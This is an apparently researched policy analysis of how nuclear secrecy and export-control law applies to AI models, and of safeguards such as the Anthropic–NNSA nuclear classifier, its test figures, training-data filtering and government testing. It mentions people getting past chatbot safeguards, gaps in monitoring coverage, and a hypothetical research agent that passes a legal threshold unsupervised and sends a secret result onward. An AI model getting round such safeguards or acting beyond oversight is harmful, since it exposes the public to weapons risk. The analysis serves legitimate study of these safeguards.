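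Section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act preserves states' power to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards, although Congress wrote it with radioactive materials in mind, not information. The Supreme Court has also left room for state law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it allowed punitive damages under Oklahoma law for a worker's plutonium contamination, even though nuclear safety is a federal matter. A state would probably lose in court if it tried to define nuclear secrets, but it would have a much better chance of defending a law that made companies pay for deaths or publish their safety plans.

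Congress has considered overriding state AI laws more directly. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

### Is an answer an export?

Export rules pose a different problem because they apply only if something has crossed a border or reached a foreigner. The Commerce Department had long held that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export, provided the company doesn't hand over source code or know-how. It took this position in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq.

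Commerce took the opposite position on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when it ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign person use them. The department was concerned about hacking, not nuclear weapons, because another company had reported a way around the models' safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. It was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June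 (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Commerce can require a licence for an item that no list controls simply by informing the exporter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how this power could apply to AI models. Commerce sent the order as a private letter, so outsiders know its reasoning mostly secondhand. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), Hoefer asks whether the supposed export was the weights, the computation that produces an answer or the capability. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Now that the restrictions are gone, the case may end without a ruling, as *The Progressive*'s did.

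A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would expressly let the Commerce Department regulate remote access. The law firm Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators also pass laws to remove doubt about powers an agency already has.

The episode is relevant to Part 810, which distinguishes among foreigners by country, whereas Commerce's order treated them all alike. Under Part 810, reactor know-how that a French engineer may receive can be off limits to an Indian one, and a user with two passports needs separate consideration. A developer that can't tell foreigners from Americans therefore can't apply Part 810's list of 51 approved destinations.

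### Four hypothetical cases

#### A chatbot advises a foreign engineer

Suppose an engineer at an Indian utility asks an American chatbot about a recurring fault in a reactor's cooling system, and the chatbot combines a dozen published papers into advice. The advice is almost certainly not Restricted Data, because it concerns civilian reactors. The British disclosure offence doesn't apply either, because it covers only enrichment.

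Part 810 is harder to apply because published papers are outside the regulation, but private analysis of them may be inside it. The Department of Energy's *Continuing Obligations Under 10 CFR Part 810* (2018), a set of training slides, warns that teaching people to interpret results may be controlled assistance even if they already have all the documents. A chatbot's tailored answer to a paying customer closely resembles that kind of teaching. But anybody can ask the chatbot the same question, so its advice is more public than a consultant's. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* takes the stricter view of similar exclusions in the Commerce and State Department rules, because an answer for one user is not publication to an unlimited audience. The stricter view is more convincing when an engineer uploads a plant's own data than when the chatbot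 explains a method as a textbook would.

The slides also state that the Department does not consider information "public" if it is available only through search engines or Wikipedia. Since developers train their models largely on web pages, much of the information a chatbot can give about reactors would then be controlled. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2018) objected that the statement contradicts Part 810, which exempts publicly available information. The firm is right about the text of Part 810, and the slides are not binding.

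If the advice is controlled, the company is the likely offender. Just Security reaches that conclusion for hosted models under Commerce's rules, because the developer decides who gets access and what safeguards to install. Under those rules, a company can owe a civil penalty even if a user tricked the model. The Department of Energy has also refused to exempt inadvertent violations of Part 810. The engineer can't apply for permission, because only the exporter may do that. Even advice to a French engineer, which a general authorization permits, usually requires a report to the Department afterwards, and no company could file one for every conversation.

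A question about centrifuges would be much more serious, because the company would need specific authorization whatever the user's country, and the answer might be Restricted Data. The British offence exempts information that is already public, but it's unclear whether the exemption covers a new combination of public facts. The offence might not reach an American company with no British presence, but it would reach a user in Leeds who repeated the answer to a colleague.

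#### A company releases open weights

Publishing a model's weights looks more like putting a reactor simulation code online than like advising a customer. Anyone can download the file, so Part 810's exclusion for publicly available technology should cover the weights, and the company needn't check anybody's nationality. Commerce took the same approach in a January 2025 rule controlling the weights of the most advanced models. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

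The legal status of the model's answers is less certain. When a foreigner runs the model at home, no American is doing anything at that moment. The government would have to argue that the company was indirectly assisting every later user, and that argument would be weak for a general-purpose model. Just Security leaves open-weight models out of its analysis because they raise separate questions.

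Publishing secret information does not end the legal restrictions on it. If a company releases model weights that would reveal Restricted Data, it has disclosed that data to the whole world, and anyone who knowingly uploads another copy may be disclosing it again. In Britain, an unlawful first publication doesn't make enrichment information legally public, so a British website that hosted the file could also be liable. The company that released the weights would bear most of the liability, provided it had the necessary state of mind, which a company that had never tested the model for nuclear secrets might lack.

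An injunction would come too late for a model whose weights are already public. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, notes that action after release won't always work, particularly for open-source models. The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 because Anthropic still controlled the model. If a Chinese developer released open weights, the American government could not withdraw the model or, in practice, compel the company to act.

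#### A research agent derives something new

An agent is a model that plans and carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Suppose a private company uses one to improve an industrial separation process, and overnight it works out a better way to separate uranium isotopes. The born secret doctrine applies whether or not a human had the idea. Officials could classify the result, as they did parts of the SILEX laser process. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Can information generated by private entities* does not require the public notice to reveal any details.

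The Department's regulation can be read two ways on whether the information is secret before that decision. New information within the definition of Restricted Data is presumed secret until the Director of the Office of Classification rules on it. But only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can decide that private information is secret, which suggests that it isn't secret until one of them does. The Department would probably expect the company to protect the result in the meantime, but the company could argue that nobody has classified it.

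The exemption for early research, which ends once a new separation method shows a "reasonable potential", also fits people better than agents. A human team would notice that it was approaching that point and could ask for advice. An agent might pass it while everyone was asleep and send the result to a shared folder or an outside contractor.

An agent that keeps its result in a log has not communicated it to any person. The company risks liability when somebody passes the result on, knowing roughly what it is. If the company intends to keep the method as a trade secret, the fundamental research exclusion does not apply, and showing the log to a foreign employee would need specific authorization under Part 810. In Britain, the company could keep the result but could not disclose it to anyone unless an exemption applied.

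#### A safety test produces a secret

A developer testing a model before release may switch off its refusals, ask it about enrichment, and get an answer that looks detailed and plausible. The company may then hold Restricted Data, and Part 1045 applies to anyone who generates such information, with or without a government contract.

A tester who does not intend harm has not committed the receiving offence. But sending the answer to an outside physicist to check it would communicate it to another person, and circulating it among colleagues might too. If any of them are foreign nationals, there may also be a deemed export. Just Security recommends that developers adopt technology control plans, which defence contractors and universities already use. These plans combine access controls, staff screening, training and records of who used what. Such a plan would address deemed exports to foreign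 staff fairly well, but it wouldn't give anyone a security clearance.

British testers have a similar problem. A developer with staff in London, such as Google DeepMind, could face the disclosure offence if one tester recklessly described a model's answer about enrichment to another. The Office for Nuclear Regulation could prevent this by issuing a class authorisation for disclosures within a testing team.

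The company and whoever forwarded the answer would be the likely defendants, though a prosecution for honest testing seems improbable. The larger concern is that the rules give companies a reason to avoid careful testing. The serious offences depend on knowledge, which testing provides, and a company that doesn't test can more easily claim that it had no reason to believe anything was wrong.

The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that these tools may produce controlled information and requires the Department's staff to follow the usual procedure for a data spill. The policy exempts research and does not bind outside developers. Those developers can write to the Director of the Office of Classification, who promises to try to answer within 60 days and not to punish anyone for asking, but including the suspected secret in the letter would create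 another copy of it.

### Filtering for secrets that developers can't see

A developer that wants to keep nuclear secrets out of its model's answers needs to know what they are. But most of the classification guides that list them are also secret, and the public lists in Part 1045 cover only broad subjects, while a filter has to allow or block particular sentences.

A developer can block a wide area around the suspected secrets, but that would also block many students, power-station engineers and safety researchers. It can block only what is obviously dangerous and accept that it may miss something. Or it can ask people with clearances to build the filter, as Anthropic did with the National Nuclear Security Administration. If such a filter is too precise, its refusals would show users which questions come close to a secret. Officials adopted the "no comment" policy to avoid that kind of confirmation.

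Just Security describes the same problem for export controls. An expert may need hours to decide whether one technical document is controlled, and the answer can depend on the recipient's nationality. A model has seconds to decide, and its only evidence of nationality is what the user says. Blocking everything that might be controlled would severely limit the model's usefulness for legitimate work, while deploying it without controls risks a violation.

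The Law Reform Institute, a research organisation, tested whether language models produce controlled information about military technology. Working with a specialist in the State Department's arms export rules, it put plain questions to models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled for at least one category of weapon or military equipment. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, and they did not publish which categories were involved. Their result doesn't carry over directly to enrichment, where much less of the detail is public.

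Fear of violating export controls also limits what outsiders can learn about these models. In *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (2025), researchers who tried ChatGPT on nuclear energy work deliberately avoided export-controlled subjects. They asked about OpenMC, a free simulation code, but not about MCNP, which the government restricts. They expected worse answers about MCNP, because less material about it is public, but they didn't check.

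The government's new AI policy may add more limits that developers cannot see. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review for the most capable models, and Forrest expects the benchmarks used to choose those models to be classified. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, the administration later refused to publish its framework for access to frontier models. Large companies can at least ask officials in private. Zhang and Henderson point out that smaller developers without those contacts will eventually reach the same capabilities, and call for a formal process that anyone can use.

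### Free speech

The First Amendment limits what the government could restrict. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect text that people create with a language model, because the people are speaking and the model is their tool. They also think courts would probably protect algorithms but not weights, since an algorithm can express an idea to other researchers, while weights mostly make a machine work. Their main precedent is mathematician Daniel Bernstein's 1990s challenge to export controls on encryption software. Judges accepted that source code can be speech, but did not extend that to code that only machines read, and the decision never became binding.

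If they are right, the government could restrict the release of a model more easily than the publication of a book containing the same facts. That would be odd, because nearly everything in the weights is lawful. The injunction in *The Progressive* case stopped one article, but an injunction against a set of weights would block everything the model can write, from poems to tax advice, to prevent a few answers about bombs.

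Mark and Scher, who favour tighter control of dangerous AI, think a licensing system for releases could survive in court if it had quick procedures and clear standards. They doubt that agencies could create one under existing law, so Congress would have to act. Classifying research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but that precedent is weaker than it looks because no higher court has ruled on whether the Act can restrict private people's speech.

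Chatbot users have a claim to receive information, even if the chatbot itself has no claim to free speech. A student who asks how centrifuges work is asking for information that any library would provide. A company may decline to answer for its own reasons, but if it refuses because officials have hinted at prosecution, the government has restricted published science without passing a law or going before a judge.

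### Moving controls to material and equipment

Zhang and Henderson end by asking whether restricting information is still the right tool. They suggest that if ordinary people have access to a model that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should concentrate on later steps. In the nuclear field, that would mean guarding uranium and plutonium, tracking centrifuge parts and watching for unusual purchases. The Frontier Model Forum's experts also thought that obtaining nuclear material was a would-be attacker's main obstacle, and Kemp argued years earlier that centrifuge know-how was no longer scarce.

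A rule against one company's chatbot does nothing about a foreign competitor's, which is a good argument against restricting facts that a model can assemble from open literature. Just Security makes a similar point about DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers that operate without comparable restrictions. It argues that American officials should consider what foreign models can already do before restricting domestic ones, just as they may consider foreign availability when restricting other goods.

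But most controls on material and equipment would not affect a state with its own uranium and factories. The argument also does not apply to secrets that models have never learned, such as the alarm setting at one port, which are still easy to protect.

The less drastic proposals would keep the present law and make it usable. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises questions under the Atomic Energy Act, and to evaluate both open-weight models and research agents. The Just Security proposal is strict compliance for the most sensitive technologies and more flexibility elsewhere, since no filter will catch everything. Neither proposal includes explicit legal protection for a developer that finds a suspected secret in its own tests and reports it promptly. Congress could add this protection without changing the definition of Restricted Data or revealing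 any of the classification guides.

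## What safeguards exist for AI models, and how well do they work?

The nuclear rules don't cover how AI developers build or filter their models, so most existing safeguards are voluntary. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training text, train the model to decline certain requests, or run automated filters on conversations. Government specialists can also test a model and report their concerns to the developer. The best-documented nuclear safeguard is the classifier that Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced in August 2025.

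### Building the nuclear classifier

The classifier labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign, much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA could not share all its secrets, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations. Anthropic says that working around these limits was harder than the technical work.

After a year of classified red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators that separate talk about developing nuclear weapons from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier.

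To test the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated many more, some concerning and some benign. A spokesperson said there were more than 300 and that the company invented them to avoid using customers' conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. The company then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. By the time of the announcement, the classifier was monitoring an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic.

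Most classification guides are secret. The list of indicators partly avoids this problem because an indicator can describe the usual subject of a worrying question without containing the answer. But a classifier built from these indicators can't determine whether Claude's reply is correct or contains Restricted Data.

It also doesn't enforce the export rules. An Indian engineer's questions about a civilian reactor would count as benign, even if Part 810 required permission to answer them. Anthropic says the indicators relate to weapon development, so they may not cover the theft and sabotage that most worried the Frontier Model Forum's experts.

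### What the test figures mean

In the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and did not flag any benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic's announcement doesn't state how many prompts of each kind there were, but these figures imply that about 73% were concerning.

The classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, so all its errors were concerning prompts that it missed. These were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% (3.8 / 5.2) of the prompts were concerning. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be 71% to 75%. In a test of roughly 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and 80 benign, and the classifier missed 11 or 12.

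False positives and false negatives are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally reported that the classifier had labelled 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful, and later corrected this to 5.2% of harmful conversations labelled as benign.

#### No false alarms in 80

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *r* of benign conversations, the chance that it gets all 80 right is (1 − *r*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3.7%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out only false-alarm rates above about 3.7%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives almost the same answer (3 ÷ 80 = 3.75%).

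The 3.7% is the highest rate that fits the result, and the real rate could be close to zero. But even a low rate matters when a company handles a huge number of conversations. The table shows what would happen if Claude had a million benign conversations about nuclear subjects and an assumed 100 concerning ones. The classifier would catch about 95 of the concerning ones.

| False-alarm rate | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
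|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 1 in 390 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

At the highest false-alarm rate, reviewers would have to go through hundreds of harmless conversations to find each concerning one, while at the lowest the classifier would work very well. The published test was too small to show which is the case. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

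The overall accuracy of 96.2% is even less informative about real use, because nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning and very few real conversations are. With the numbers in the table, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

The detection rate is more reliable because it comes from more prompts, about 220. The true share of missed conversations is probably between 3% and 9%, if real conversations resemble the test prompts. They may not, because Anthropic generated the test prompts from the NNSA's examples and says the prompts were clear cases. It also refined the classifier between rounds, and its announcement doesn't mention using new prompts for the final scores. If it reused the earlier ones, the scores are probably somewhat too high.

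### Performance in real use

The classifier produced false alarms after Anthropic deployed it. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic's second tool, hierarchical summarization, reviews many flagged conversations together, and it correctly identified these as harmless.

Anthropic did not publish the number of false alarms, so the closest row of the table is unknown. The second tool makes the classifier's own false-alarm rate less important, as long as that tool rarely dismisses a real case by mistake. Anthropic has not published how often this happens either.

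In the one example of successful detection, Anthropic's own red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged them. This is a fairer test than the synthetic one because the testers were not trying to suit the classifier, but they were still professionals writing prompts meant to look dangerous. It is much harder to learn what the classifier misses in real use, since a missed conversation looks the same in the records as a harmless one.

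Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons, according to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*. None of the seven is nuclear. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried to misuse Anthropic's models for nuclear purposes, because Anthropic presents the cases as the most notable ones rather than a full count, and it might withhold a nuclear case at the government's request.

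#### Partial coverage

A classifier that monitored only a tenth of Claude's traffic would miss about nine in ten concerning conversations, however accurate it was. Monitoring a sample is a sensible way to try out a new tool, and it can still reveal a trend or a persistent user, but it can't reliably stop any one dangerous answer.

Filter coverage can also lapse by accident. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This did not involve the nuclear classifier, and contractors are a less worrying group than the public, but the lapse was in an area that Anthropic treats as one of its most serious risks.

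### Refusals and layers of protection

Developers also train the models themselves to decline dangerous requests, which doesn't require a separate filter. The results vary from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless questions on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that its testers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and obtained feasible plans for attacks with explosives or on the power grid, but none on nuclear matters.

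Anthropic uses several safeguards at once against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, since any one of them can fail. Classifiers check conversations as they happen, and the company decides who is exempt from these checks. It also pays outsiders to report weaknesses, has procedures for responding quickly when someone finds one, and protects the models' weights from theft. Anthropic judges the remaining risk of catastrophe to be low but not negligible.

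Anthropic's voluntary policy has no separate threshold for nuclear weapons, and none of the four categories of catastrophic risk in its February 2026 *Risk Report* is specifically nuclear. General refusal training might still stop something the nuclear classifier missed, but there is no published nuclear equivalent of the full system of biological safeguards.

The classifier's perfect score on benign prompts also looks optimistic given experience in other subjects. Anthropic warns that its cybersecurity filters, despite much work on them, will block some harmless uses because it chose a wide safety margin. A nuclear filter strict enough to catch almost every harmful request would probably block some harmless questions from students and reactor engineers.

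### Removing material from training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing passages that a filter flags from its training text. This appeals to developers of open-weight models, who can't filter conversations after release. Anthropic's system card briefly mentions filtering training data with classifiers and other methods, but doesn't list the subjects filtered.

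Some experimental evidence shows that filtering training data works. In August 2025 Anthropic researchers described training models from scratch on text with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons removed. Scores on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Filtering therefore removed about a third of the models' advantage over guessing, with little effect on ordinary abilities. The effect was real but small, and the unfiltered model had little harmful knowledge to remove.

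The same month, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere reported a stronger result for biology. They filtered dangerous information out of the training text of models with about 7 billion weights. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, far more than models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that appeared in the conversation, for example from a search tool.

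#### Limits for nuclear topics

Filtering training data suits biology better than nuclear engineering, because developers don't know the nuclear secrets they would have to remove. Security markings are a poor guide because many old declassified reports still carry them, and someone who repeats a secret on a forum is unlikely to add any.

If the developer instead removes whole subjects from the training data, it loses much useful material. The same isotope physics appears in textbooks on power-station fuel and in medical papers, and a model trained without it would be of little use to a reactor engineer. The developer would also gain little, since the same books are in any university library.

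Filtering training data is most useful for preventing a model from recalling sensitive information. It is harder to prevent a model from combining public facts, since a model with a search tool can look them up. It is also harder to prevent a model from deriving something new, because that depends on general ability in physics and mathematics, which developers don't want to remove.

Filtered material may also return through text written by other models. Developers train new models partly on such text, and an older, unfiltered model could reproduce some of what the filter removed. Developers would have to filter this text as well.

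For nuclear subjects, the most promising use of filtering is therefore narrow. A developer could remove documents that officials identify as leaked or released by mistake, but the "no comment" policy discourages officials from identifying them.

### Sharing the classifier with other companies

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum and hoped other developers would build similar filters with the NNSA, but it left the choice to each company.

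A company spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. That is probably true of the software, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the gap between a company and a security agency was the most difficult part. Another developer would need the NNSA to share the indicators, staff who are allowed to see them, and someone at the agency to check the labels. A large American company could arrange this, but a small one might get no response from the NNSA, and the agency would not share the indicators with a Chinese developer.

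Sharing the filter with other developers would make coverage more even, since a filter on Claude doesn't stop a user who goes to another chatbot. It would also give more people access to the indicators, and a leak would show outsiders what American officials consider suspicious. If every company used the same list, they would all miss the same things. These are reasons to limit who sees the list, but not to keep the method from other developers.

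None of this helps with open-weight models. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it.

### A cloud for secret data

On 30 June 2026 the NNSA opened a cloud computing system with Amazon Web Services that can handle Restricted Data up to the Secret level. NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud environment authorised to process such data across the whole agency. It connects the agency's laboratories, production plants and other sites, which will use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis.

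The cloud will also support the NNSA's part in the Genesis Mission, a national programme that President Trump started in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. The announcement doesn't mention testing commercial models for nuclear risk, but specialists could use the cloud for that by putting a model in the same secure system as the classified facts they need to check its answers. Such tests were already possible, since the NNSA red-teamed Claude in a top secret environment, a higher classification level than the new cloud's.

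The cloud mainly makes it easier for weapon scientists to use modern computing on secret work, but it also brings a risk. If the NNSA trained a model on Restricted Data, it would have to protect the weights as it protects the documents. A separate secret-level system is a good place to keep such a model, which would be much harder to control if somebody copied it to an ordinary network.

### Government testing after the Pentagon dispute

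The NNSA's work with Anthropic became uncertain on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work.

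The order, which gave agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's technology, directly affected the nuclear laboratories. Claude was available throughout the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in March that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology. The department did not respond when FedScoop asked about its plans.

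#### The courts

Anthropic sued over the designation in two courts, with different results. In August, a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). That court permanently blocked the designation (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*).

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, which rested on a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's restrictions might make military operations fail. By then the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models, an official said in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off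 Anthropic by October* (2026).

The appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so the Department of Energy can still work with the company. But the nuclear testing was a voluntary partnership, so the ruling doesn't guarantee that it will continue.

#### Did the nuclear tests continue?

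Neither side has publicly settled this question. There is good reason to think the tests could have continued, because other agencies kept working with Anthropic during the dispute. In June, Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported that American intelligence agencies had used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in sensitive government computers. The official said the model found some within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them.

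That exercise tested the government's computers, though, and an agency has an interest in finding its own weaknesses. Testing whether Claude gives nuclear secrets to strangers mostly protects the public, so officials under orders to drop a supplier might be more willing to postpone it. Another route is the voluntary review under the executive order of 2 June, which can last up to a month before a model's release. It covers national security risks in general, so it might not include nuclear questions.

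If the tests stopped, the classifier could keep running because Anthropic already has the indicators, but it would gradually become less useful. The NNSA compiled the indicators from its work with the models of 2024 and early 2025, and newer models are much better at combining public facts and solving physics problems. Anthropic could update the software by itself, but it would need the NNSA to tell it about new signs of danger that depend on classified knowledge.

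Before the dispute, Anthropic had hoped to expand its work with the Department of Energy, and its account of the Genesis Mission listed the classifier among their past projects together. The dispute was over autonomous weapons and surveillance, not nuclear secrets, but a safeguard that depends on goodwill between one company and one agency can be lost in an unrelated dispute.

### State laws

California and New York have made some safety practices compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

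The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if this could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in response includes tiers for rating what models can do in each area of risk.

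New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows a similar approach. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

Both laws mainly require disclosure. A company must explain what it does about nuclear risk, but neither law requires a nuclear classifier, a specific detection rate or tests by people with security clearances. Companies may also leave out details that would endanger national security. This exception is reasonable, but because of it outsiders may learn least about the nuclear safeguards that matter most.

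California's definition also excludes a model's answer if the same information is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. A chatbot that explains a reactor textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the law. The law is less clear about a model that combines scattered public facts into something no single source contains. The answer depends on whether "substantially similar" refers to the separate facts or to the combination, a distinction that also matters in the American rule on classification by compilation.
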